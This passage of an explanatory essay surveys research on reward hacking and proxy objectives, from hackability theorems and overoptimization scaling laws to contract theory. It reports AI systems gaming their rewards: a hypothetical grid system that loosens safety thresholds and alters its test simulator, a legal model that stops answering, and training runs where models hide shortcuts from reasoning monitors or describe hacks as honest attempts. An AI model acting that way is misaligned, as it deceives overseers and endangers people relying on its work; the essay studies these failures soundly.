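where J₁ and J₂ are the expected total rewards under the two functions. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable. They may still differ, because one can treat two policies as equal while the other separates them.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, who rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable: the robot may neglect the kitchen, but it can't raise its score by doing less good overall. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Rounding can also make a proxy hackable. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a reward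 of 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same reward is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

The safe cases depend on the robot having only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. Suppose it can also choose to clean a room with some probability, and the owner again values all rooms equally but rewards only the attic and bedroom. Always cleaning only the attic earns a reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the attic 99% of the time and the kitchen every time earns 0.99 but is worth 1.99. The robot can now gain 0.01 in reward by switching from the second policy to the first, which reduces the value to the owner by 0.99.

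Skalse and colleagues consider any set of policies that includes at least one policy together with every sufficiently small adjustment to its probabilities. They prove that two reward functions can be unhackable on such a set only if they rank all the policies in the same order, or if one of them is constant and so gives no guidance. The theorem holds in every environment with finitely many states and actions.

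The reason is that expected reward is linear in a policy's *visit counts*, which record how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps usually counting for less. Expected reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the visit count. So each reward function has one direction in the space of visit counts in which expected reward rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in visit counts raises one expected reward and lowers the other. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a summary of the paper on the Alignment Forum, contrasts this with curves. One curve can be flat for negative numbers and rise for positive ones while another rises everywhere, so no step raises one and lowers the other. The flat stretch makes the first curve a safe simplification of the second. A linear function that is flat in one place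 along a line is flat all along it, so a reward function can't leave out a distinction in only some circumstances.

The set of available policies therefore matters a great deal, but the obvious ways to restrict it don't help. A designer might consider only policies with close to the maximum reward, or only policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. Both sets still leave room for small adjustments in every direction, so the theorem applies to them. It also applies to the set of policies close to a trusted starting policy.

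For a finite set of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The proof changes the reward function gradually until it is about to reverse its ranking of some pair of policies. At that point the two policies are tied, and the changed reward function is the partner. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects an error in the theorem, which required only that at least two policies have different visit counts. With exactly two such policies, any reward function that isn't constant must rank one above the other, so a second non-constant reward function can only match or reverse that ranking. The corrected theorem requires that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on a single line.

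This exception gives designers little practical help. According to the Alignment Forum summary, it works essentially because a reward function can be changed very slightly without changing how it ranks a finite list of policies. The partner is then nearly the same function and would be about as hard to write down as the original. An owner who wants a simple reward for the robot needs a much bigger simplification.

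*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory to systems that plan with a mistaken model of their surroundings. Such a model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the reverse is true. This is also essentially unavoidable when policies can vary smoothly, but it is not guaranteed for finite sets of policies. So even a system with a perfect objective could choose badly because it was wrong about what its actions would do.

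### What hackability leaves open

If people want a machine to do one job without acting against their broader values, a reward function written for the job alone is a proxy for those values. The proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as those values do. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest that a reward function must capture broad human values or risk failure, and that alternatives to maximising a reward may be more promising.

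They caution that hackability means only that a bad step exists, and training may never take it. Their definition also treats both directions of disagreement alike, so a proxy can count as hackable because it gives a low score to a very good policy. In their example, a system learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that its reward would undervalue a policy that did. A looser definition might ignore small disagreements or weight each one by how likely training is to encounter it.

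*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, calls the requirement of unhackability too restrictive and proposes a threshold instead. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates their definition. The proxy must first be reasonable, meaning that it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. It is then hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. Merely falling short of the best possible result does not count as reward hacking. This definition is Neth's actual proxy loss with a reference policy in place of a starting state. By this standard, a move from (3, 3) to (4.25, 0) would count as hacking, but a move from (2, 2) to the same point would not.

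Even a real loss may be small. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a robot that knocks over a vase. Its owner would have been better off without the robot, but nobody would call the loss a catastrophe. The paper measures harm on a scale with two fixed points. The *baseline value* is what people would get if nobody deployed the system. The *orthogonal value* is what they would get if the world followed a course unrelated to their preferences. That is usually far worse, because people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves. If the baseline value is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0, a system that leaves people at 99 has done slight harm, as the robot did, and one that leaves them at 5 has undone nearly all of that work. The worst possible value would be a poor substitute for the orthogonal value, because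 only a malicious system would aim for it.

### How much information must a safe reward carry?

An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), estimates how much a designer would have to convey to avoid catastrophe. A *consequentialist* objective, in their sense, scores outcomes and ignores how the system achieved them. The designer fixes such a proxy reward in advance. The system then learns everything about its environment and chooses the policy that maximises the expected proxy.

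Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a system that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The system loosens the thresholds, so there are fewer shutdowns, and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designers could rule out both tricks once they knew of them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

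Their theorem gives a lower bound on I, the number of bits of information that the proxy must carry about the true reward if the expected result is to stay above a safety threshold V:

I ≥ D/p

Here p concerns *attainability*. A fully informed system may be able to bring about a particular outcome in some environments and not in others, and the designer doesn't know which environment is the real one. Averaged over this uncertainty, p is the system's chance of success with the most attainable outcome. D depends on V and on a second number, q, which is roughly the value of maximising a reward that has nothing to do with what people want. It is the KL divergence between two weighted coins, one that lands heads with probability V and one that does so with probability q:

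D = V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))

A simple case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose that each outcome is either safe or unsafe, independently of the others, and that one outcome in a thousand is attainable. Marklund and colleagues imagine sorting the outcomes at random into a thousand groups, only one of which will be attainable. The system will pick the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. Because the designer doesn't know which group it will be, the proxy must usually rank a safe outcome highest in every group. Each group requires at least D bits, and information about one group doesn't help with the others, so the total is at least 1,000 × D bits.

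If V is 0.5 and q is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance, the proxy must carry about 4 billion bits. A person who chooses between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so supplying that much information would take at least 4 billion choices. Lowering q to 0.000001 raises D only to about 9 bits, but making every outcome a thousand times less attainable multiplies the bound by a thousand.

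Marklund and colleagues give much larger figures, which overstate what the theorem requires. A single outcome for the grid software is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of bits. But D measures the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far less than a full description of one. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, the designer needs about ten bits to find one, however long the logs are. D reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

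### Testing the assumptions of the bound

The theorem also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so knowing that one outcome is good tells us nothing about any other. Human preferences do not satisfy this assumption. If a year in which a grid runs smoothly is a good outcome, so is the same year with one log entry a second later. To deal with this, Marklund and colleagues prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and rewards are independent across groups. The bound has the same form, but p is now the chance of attaining the most attainable group.

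They argue that this need not make the bound much smaller. Their grid example assumes that the outcomes within a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, so p stays the same. But p can be much larger if attainability varies within a group. If a group contains a billion outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, then at least one is attainable about 63% of the time, and the factor 1/p drops from a billion to about 1.6. Neither extreme is realistic, but people normally ask for broad kinds of outcome, such as a grid that stays on, and a capable system can usually find some way to bring about such an outcome even when any exact sequence of events is unattainable.

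A defender of the bound could reply that broad groups can contain both good and bad outcomes. "A grid that stays on" includes the grid with the loosened safety thresholds, and a system that searches hard enough may find that one. So the bound is informative only to the extent that good and bad outcomes lie close together in ways the designer cannot describe. Marklund and colleagues do not measure how often that happens.

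The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of which outcomes are possible. This is doubtful on Earth, as their later paper explains, because people have improved their surroundings and evolution has adapted them to the air they breathe. Outcomes reachable from the present world are therefore likely to be better for people than outcomes in general, at least for a system that can't change the world very much.

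The theorem's other large assumption is that the system knows its environment and finds the exact maximum of its proxy. Marklund and colleagues stress that the danger comes from this competence, since a robot with an untrained network would just fall over. They also prove that a suitably limited optimiser can do better than an uninformed policy even if its proxy carries very little information, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. They leave open whether the bound applies to most current AI systems, which developers train for a limited time and then deploy with fixed parameters. Such a system isn't explicitly maximising anything once it is in use, though it might behave as if it were.

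### Training errors add a further gap

Every result so far takes for granted that the machine maximises the objective its designers gave it. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call this the Objective Satisfaction Assumption and argue that it is almost certainly false for any real system. They divide the shortfall into three parts:

- *Approximation error* arises because a network of limited size can't represent the best possible model.
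- *Estimation error* arises because developers train on a finite sample of situations, which differs from those the system will meet later.
- *Optimisation error* arises because training finds only an approximate solution, even for the sample.

Maier and colleagues treat all three errors as zero or positive. But optimisation error can be negative, since a model that stops training early sometimes does better on new cases than one that fits its sample perfectly. This doesn't justify the assumption, because the three errors would still have to cancel exactly.

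Estimation error is the most important of the three for their argument, because it changes the objective itself. A vision model that learns to recognise insects from ordinary photographs may rely on the leaves in the background and fail to recognise an insect on a plain surface. Leaves and insects appeared together in the training photographs, so the training objective did not reward telling them apart. The model has learned a proxy for the developers' objective, which was already a proxy for what they wanted. A system can also change the conditions it was trained for, as when a recommender's suggestions alter what its users like.

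Maier and colleagues go on to make a much stronger claim, that active harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation, and that developers need a principled limit on that optimisation. They build on the results on heavy-tailed error by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and by Majka and El-Mhamdi, and argue that because nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can check in advance whether the error has the heavier tail. They are right that nobody can check this, but ignorance of the tails is not evidence that they are heavy, and those that Kwa and colleagues sampled looked mostly light. A limit might still be a sensible precaution, given how bad the worst case would be.

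Training errors also weaken the case for harm in one respect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem and the information bound both describe a machine that reaches the maximum of its proxy, but a trained system that falls short may stop while the omitted features are still in reasonable condition. In Neth's example, a process that started at (2, 2) and raised x only to 4 would have increased true utility by half. However, a system that has learned the wrong objective may fall short of the declared maximum because it is pursuing something else, and then the shortfall doesn't indicate how much harm it might do.

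## What happens when AI systems are trained hard on a proxy, and what limits the damage?

Detecting when a proxy fails requires a separate way to judge what it stands for, which makes experiments on language models expensive. Developers often train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train the language model to score highly on it. To find out whether the answers are improving along with the score, they would have to keep paying people to compare answers throughout training.

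### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the labels to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family, which is now very old, against one proxy at a time and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

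They did this with reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

The curves were regular enough to fit with simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the original model and the optimised one, so that d measures how far optimisation has moved the model. The gold score R, which starts at zero, is then roughly

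R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

Here α reflects how fast the gold score climbs at first, and β how strongly it bends back down. With best-of-n sampling, the score peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. If the best of 32 answers gave the highest gold score, the best of 60,000 would on average be no better than a single answer. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after looking only at values of n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to 60,000.

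Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score held up for longer. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes of language model, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher score, but their gold scores peaked at nearly the same distance.

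Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to extremal failure, because under regressional failure with normally distributed error the score would keep rising. Suppose that longer answers were always better in the data used to train the reward model. The reward model would learn to give long answers high scores, and optimisation would produce answers far longer than any in that data, at lengths where the extra words no longer help. In other experiments, the researchers had seen models give very long answers to simple questions.

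The gold model is only a proxy for what people want. Human judges can prefer an answer that merely looks right, and this experiment could not detect that kind of failure. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warned that the formulas might not hold for models that could. However, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers found the same rise and fall when they trained language models directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

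### Why the curve turns down

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) studied much smaller systems, in which they could work out exactly what happens. Their agents moved around grids, along the edge of a cliff, through branching trees and through randomly generated environments. The intended quantity was a "true" reward function, which the researchers knew but did not use in training. They made proxies by mixing two randomly drawn reward functions, the true one and another, in proportions that varied how close each proxy was to the true reward, from very close to very distant.

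They optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. That figure depends on the environments they chose and how they drew the rewards, so it doesn't indicate how often a commercial training run will fail. It does show that this pattern is common but not inevitable.

Their explanation uses the same visit counts as Skalse and colleagues' theorem. The possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function points in some direction through it. Training starts inside the solid and moves roughly in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. Eventually training reaches a face of the solid and has to move along it. The proxy still rises in this new direction, but the true reward may fall.

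Suppose a robot does two chores x and y times, and its battery allows any mix with x + 2y ≤ 6. The proxy is x + y. The table follows the robot from (1, 1) in the direction that increases the proxy fastest until it reaches the battery limit at (2, 2), and then along the limit to (6, 0), where the proxy is highest. The last two columns show two things its owner might want.

| | Proxy: x + y | If the owner wants x + 3y | If the owner wants 2x + 3y |
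|---|---|---|---|
| Start, at (1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Battery limit, at (2, 2) | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| End, at (6, 0) | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The proxy is about 27 degrees away from x + 3y but only about 11 degrees away from 2x + 3y. An owner who wants x + 3y loses during the slide along the limit, while an owner who wants 2x + 3y gains throughout. Real problems have many more dimensions, so training runs into one limit after another. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if training follows the steepest path, the proxy's slope gets shallower at each turn, which makes a reversal in the true reward increasingly likely as optimisation goes on.

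### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an open language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy measured only how much an answer looked like a lawyer's work, using a weighted sum of citations (weight 1), legal jargon (0.7) and length (0.3). Correctness did not affect the reward. The researchers measured accuracy, their real goal, using the correct answers supplied with LegalBench, a public set of legal reasoning tasks. They tested the model on 320 questions it had not seen in training.

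| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, out of those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Average number of citations | 0.06 | 0.61 |

The model mostly stopped giving answers. The answers it did give were right slightly more often than before, but there were only 35 of them. On a smaller test set, it answered five questions and got one right. So we can't tell from the study whether the model kept its legal ability.

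Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention and prove that never answering is an optimal response to any proxy of this kind that doesn't penalise abstention. The proof assumes that a model can write an equally long and lawyerly text with or without an answer at the end. It therefore shows that the proxy gives the model no reason to answer, but not that it gives the model a reason to avoid answering.

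The missing reason may be an accident of the set-up. The researchers limited each response to 256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and told the model to put its answer last. The reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, more than would fit. Over the second half of training the average response was 250 tokens long, so the limit may have cut off many answers. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations until someone reruns the trained model with a higher limit.

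I would put little weight on this as a case of a good proxy going bad, because before training the model was barely better than a coin toss on the questions it answered, and its longer, more lawyerly responses were slightly less likely to be right. It is better evidence of how completely a model can lose something its reward leaves out, even something as basic as answering the question.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

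Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The training run was small and was not part of any model that Google released.

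During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but the shortcuts themselves did not become rarer. Google found that features of the finished solutions that tend to accompany reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

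Google wanted a model that took fewer shortcuts, and the features of the solutions were an indirect measure of this. Their advantage is that the penalty on the reasoning did not act on them directly. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This makes it likely that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the original run.

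This looks like causal failure. Talk of shortcuts was a sign that the model was taking them, and training suppressed the sign, much as the drugs in CAST suppressed extra heartbeats. The developers also lost a way to find out about the problem. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Stopping early

If the intended quantity rises before it falls, the obvious remedy is to stop training at the peak. Researchers with a gold model can easily find that peak, but most developers can't measure the intended quantity, so they need a stopping rule that uses only the proxy.

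Karwowski and colleagues provide a rule for when to stop training. It requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The rule stops training once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. Beyond that point, the return under at least one reward function within angle θ of the proxy would start to fall.

In the robot example, the proxy's slope along the battery limit is about 0.32 of its original slope. An owner who knows only that the proxy is within 27 degrees of the true goal should stop at (2, 2), because sin 27° is about 0.45, which is greater than 0.32. If the limit is 11 degrees, it is safe to go on, because sin 11° is only about 0.2. Stopping is the right choice if the true goal is x + 3y, but if it is 2x + 3y, stopping gives up 2 of a possible 12 points.

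In the experiments too, the rule prevented a fall in every case, but it reduced the reward by 10% to 44% on average, depending on the size and type of environment. Since the true reward fell in fewer than a fifth of the original experiments, the rule often guarded against a fall that would not have happened. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly for cases where avoiding a fall is essential. It gives no guarantee if θ is too small, so its user still has to know roughly how good the proxy is.

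Early stopping also helps only if training first produces a worthwhile improvement. In the legal study, accuracy on the smaller test set fell from 50% after 15 training steps to 44% after 30 and 33% after 45, out of 476 steps in all. With a proxy like that, it may be better not to train on it at all.

### Staying close to a starting policy

Another approach lets training run but keeps the model close to a policy that people already trust to some extent. For language models, the usual tool is the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that it worked only as a form of early stopping. At any given distance from the original model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They cautioned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

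Sahoo and Shenk also used a KL penalty, though a light one, and accuracy still collapsed. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a more worrying result from experiments on open models. With a KL penalty, the models still learned to hack their reward, but their written reasoning misleadingly described an honest attempt at the problem.

Part of the trouble is that KL divergence rises only slightly when a very rare output becomes much more common, a property that Kwa and colleagues used in their theorem about heavy-tailed rewards. *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw and colleagues, proposes penalising the *chi-squared divergence* (χ²) between the visit counts of the new policy and the old one. This is the squared proportional change in how often each thing happens, averaged over what the old policy did. If the original model produces some output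 once in a billion attempts and the new model produces it once in a hundred, the KL divergence is only about 0.15, but χ² is about 100,000.

Laidlaw and colleagues back the proposal with a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the starting policy, and measure gains in average reward in standard deviations under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √χ²)/ρ

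The subtracted term is the largest proxy gain that a policy change of this size could get from the part of the proxy uncorrelated with the true reward. If ρ is 0.9, the proxy gain is 1 and √χ² is 1.2, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.53. If the policy moved further for the same proxy gain, so that √χ² is 3, the bound is −0.34 and no longer guarantees improvement. In the paper's experiments, which included language model training, this penalty prevented reward hacking better than the usual one did.

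Goldilocks' Law, from Marklund and colleagues, explains why staying close to the starting point can help even when the proxy is very poor. They start with an agent that knows nothing and picks at random among policies that look equally good. They then apply a pressure λ, which multiplies the probability of each policy by exp(λ × its expected proxy reward) before rescaling. When λ is tiny, the expected true reward changes by about λ times the covariance between the proxy and the true reward across those policies. Even a slightly informative proxy can make that covariance positive, in which case a small λ raises the expected true reward. When λ is very large, the agent picks the policy with the highest proxy reward, and the information bound from their other theorem applies.

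Marklund and colleagues prove that with any amount of information above zero, optimizing some proxy with some amount of pressure beats the agent's starting point, as long as some of the policies that looked equally good can turn out better than others. They don't show how to find the right pressure, and the gain could be minute. They also point out that the great promise of highly capable AI is that it might do things people don't know how to do, such as curing cancer. A system that must stay close to what it already does is less likely to discover how.

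### Using several proxies at once

Using several proxies may help when any one of them can be gamed, and the regressional model gives some support for this. Suppose that quality has a variance of 1 and each proxy has an error with a variance of 1. With one proxy, half of an unusually high score reflects real quality. With the average of four proxies whose errors are independent, the share rises to 80%. But proxies often have errors in common. If half of each proxy's error variance is common to all of them, four proxies raise the share to only about 62%, and adding more can't raise it above 67%.

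All the proxies can leave out the same thing. The legal model's reward already combined three measures, and none of them depended on whether there was an answer, so a fourth measure of style would not have helped. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem supports this, since maximising any combination of proxies will still sacrifice a feature that none of them includes.

Sahoo and Shenk ran into the same problem when they designed a separate score to warn of responses that looked authoritative, whether or not they were right. The score depended almost entirely on length, which the reward also encouraged. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, so the score could no longer distinguish between them. Another check tested whether citations had a plausible form. All twelve case names extracted after training passed, including five mentions of "Boxx v. Long", which looked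 like a memorised pattern. A second measure is useful to the extent that it fails for different reasons from the first.

### Changing the proxy when it fails

All these remedies keep the proxy fixed, but developers can also replace it during training. Usually, they collect new human comparisons of the model's current answers, train a new reward model on them and continue training. This deals with extremal failure directly, because the new reward model learns from the unfamiliar answers that the old one misjudged.

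Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If developers divide a reinforcement learning run of total distance d into k equal parts, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

βd ln k

This treats the run as k short runs, each starting fresh. It assumes that α and β stay the same and that distances add up, neither of which Gao and colleagues tested over repeated rounds. They expect the formula to fail when the short runs become very short. New reward models also don't reduce the ordinary error reflected in α.

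In the legal study, the researchers suggest several untested changes to the reward. One is a bonus for correct answers, which would have to be more than about 2 to make a short correct answer worthwhile, because a bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 on the original proxy and a typical response late in training scored about 1. They also suggest a penalty for not answering, a lower cap on the reward for length, and counting only citations that appear in a database of real cases. A simpler change is to ask for the answer first.

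Neth objects that to change the proxy, people need some access to what they really want, both to know that the proxy has failed and to choose a replacement. If they had that access, they could have pursued what they want from the start instead of using a proxy.

The objection is strong when nobody can judge the results, but people often have a good measure that is too slow or expensive to use all the time. Doctors judged heart drugs by their effect on extra heartbeats because finding out whether a drug saves lives takes a large trial, and one such trial, CAST, was enough to discredit the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues suggest a similar approach for reinforcement learning. Their stopping rule identifies when uncertainty about the true reward begins to matter, so developers could save expensive expert judgements for that point and then continue training with a better proxy.

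Some failures are also much easier to recognise than success. Giving a bonus for correct legal answers requires somebody who knows the law to judge them, but anyone can see when a response contains no answer. Google discovered that its penalty was hiding shortcuts without having a complete definition of good reasoning.

Neth's objection still limits how much this can help, because developers can only correct the failures they notice. Marklund and colleagues suggest continually updating the reward as the designer comments on the system's behavior and the system asks about outcomes it is unsure of. They leave open whether this would prevent a catastrophe. An update would come too late if the first visible sign of a bad proxy were a grid-wide blackout.

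When a proxy fails less drastically, changing it would often be better than keeping it. Developers who check a reward against occasional careful judgements should expect to find faults, especially after hard training has taken the system into situations they did not foresee. They then have good reason to change the declared objective, even if what they want has stayed the same.

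## Why might a declared objective be an incomplete statement of a wider one?

Few written objectives include everything their writers want, so people often have to change an objective even though they still want the same thing. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) illustrates this with a contract for peas. A buyer promises a farmer $200 for 100 pounds of peas, delivered next Tuesday. This apparently complete contract has no clause for a hurricane that wipes out the crop, or for peas that arrive rotten. Yet the parties did not intend to make the farmer deliver after the hurricane or the buyer pay for rotten peas.

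Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what the agent will receive for every action in every state of the world. Nobody writes such a contract, because even twenty events that may or may not happen combine into more than a million possible states. A reward function is supposed to specify a machine's rewards just as completely. Its designers usually get the rewards right for the situations they thought about, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that errors in other situations are routine and largely unavoidable.

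### Why people leave gaps

Economists and legal scholars have several explanations for why contracts are incomplete, and most also apply to reward functions. The table illustrates them with the peas.

| Reason for the gap | In the contract for peas | In a reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Limited foresight | Neither party thinks of a hurricane | The designers don't imagine a boat circling for points |
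| Cost of thinking and drafting | A lawyer would cost more than the peas | Covering rare cases would take too much engineering time |
| Terms that nobody can verify | A court couldn't establish how good the peas tasted | No known training method can teach the system what the designers want |
| Planned revision | The parties expect to renegotiate when they know the size of the harvest | The designers expect to adjust the reward after trials |
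| Strategy | The farmer doesn't ask for a flood clause, because asking would reveal that the field floods | The designers hide information that would distort what the system learns |

Some gaps in contracts are deliberate. People who know little today may do better to settle a question later, or to leave it to a court that will have better information. The parallel with machines is weakest for gaps left for strategic reasons, since a designer doesn't bargain with a reward function. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a learning algorithm that coped better with a new setting when its designers hid information about its training setting, but that gap is more in what the system knows than in its objective.

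An objective may also leave out something that its designer cares about and can easily measure. A school could pay its teachers by their pupils' test scores, but the economists Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that a fixed salary can be better, because a bonus for scores would draw effort away from creative problem-solving and other things that are hard to measure. A fixed salary therefore doesn't mean that the school is indifferent to test scores. Similarly, the designers of a self-driving car might reward speed less than they otherwise would if they have no reliable way to reward courtesy to other drivers.

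Sometimes whoever declares an objective hasn't worked out the wider one. Ribbonfarm's *Overpowered Metrics Eat Underspecified Goals* (2016) argues that most people and organisations only "sort-of know" what they want. If a farmer has promised peas to two buyers and a hurricane destroys half the crop, there may be no fact about what any of them meant to happen in that case, and they would have to decide.

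### How law and custom fill the gaps

Suppose designers train a robot to carry boxes across an empty room and reward it for each box. If somebody later leaves a vase in its path, the robot will knock it over, because the vase doesn't affect the reward. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute the difference to *implied terms*, the obligations that law and custom add to a written contract. A worker who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel guilty. These terms also protect the worker, who needn't finish the job if the employer locks the door.

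A rule against breaking vases, or a penalty for disturbing the room, wouldn't be enough. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for injured patients, nobody will care about a vase. But if the vase is sacred, the patients themselves may believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose machines that can predict which actions a community would condemn and count the predicted condemnation against those actions, rather than having designers build in the norms of a particular community.

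Such a machine needs both a prediction of what people would condemn and a reason to act on it. People usually acquire the two together, since they learn what others condemn partly by suffering the consequences of doing it. A robot could predict perfectly that knocking over the vase would upset everyone and still do it, if the prediction had no effect on its reward.

Implied terms also come from the community, so they don't always match what the author wanted. An employer may secretly hope that somebody will smash a partner's ugly vase, but the worker should still walk around it.

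### Official and operative goals

A contract for peas is specific but fails in cases it doesn't cover, whereas a mission statement is too vague. *The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations* (1961), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, distinguishes official from operative goals. *Official goals* are the general purposes that an organisation puts in its charter, annual reports and public statements. Perrow called them "purposely vague and general". They don't settle which way to pursue a goal, or which goal comes first when several conflict. *Operative goals* are the ends that the organisation seeks through its actual policies.

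OpenStax's *17.4 Goals or Outcome Statements*, part of a management textbook, gives the example of a university that aims to be "the school of first choice", which is too vague to base a budget on. Perrow's main example was the general hospital, which still has this problem. *Dual Goals, Dual Agency*, a commentary on hospital management, points out that a hospital has to treat patients well and stay solvent, and that neither goal clearly takes priority. Managers can't tell from a charter that promises excellent care whether to close a ward that loses money, but their decision would reveal something about the hospital's operative goals.

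Perrow traced operative goals to whoever holds power in an organisation. An organisation has to raise capital, gain legitimacy, find skilled people and coordinate their work, and the most critical of these tasks at a given time tends to determine which group dominates. That group's training and private interests then shape what the organisation does. Of two hospitals with the same charter, one desperate for money might defer to the trustees who can raise it, while one that depends on scarce surgical skills might defer to its surgeons.

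Vagueness can also be useful to the people who write official goals. Kerr's 1995 update of *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* applies Perrow's distinction to politicians. "All Americans are entitled to health care" offends almost nobody. Voters say they want candidates to explain where the money will come from and which other goals will have to wait, but those details give them something to oppose, and they tend to punish candidates who provide them.

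An organisation may have no single wider objective behind its official goals. Kotlar, De Massis and colleagues (2018), in *Organizational Goals*, review a tradition that began in 1963 with Cyert and March, who held that only individuals have goals. On this view, shareholders, managers and employees bargain, and the firm's goals are whatever terms they reach. If ten board members approve a mission statement for ten different reasons, there may be no single answer to what they meant by it.

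### What a wish leaves out

Even a single author with settled values will leave most of them out of a request. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines someone in a wheelchair whose mother is trapped in a burning building. This person has an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until it gets a chosen outcome. It can't understand English, so the user tells it to favour outcomes in which the mother's body is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

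A third attempt at wording the wish would reassure nobody. The wisher forbids an explosion after foreseeing that it would kill the mother, and each new rule records one such judgement. There are too many possible events to cover this way, just as there are too many chess positions to program a computer with a move for each. The wisher also cares about more than the mother's survival, including whether she is burned or traumatised, whether anyone else dies saving her, and, to a lesser extent, what happens to the family dog. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

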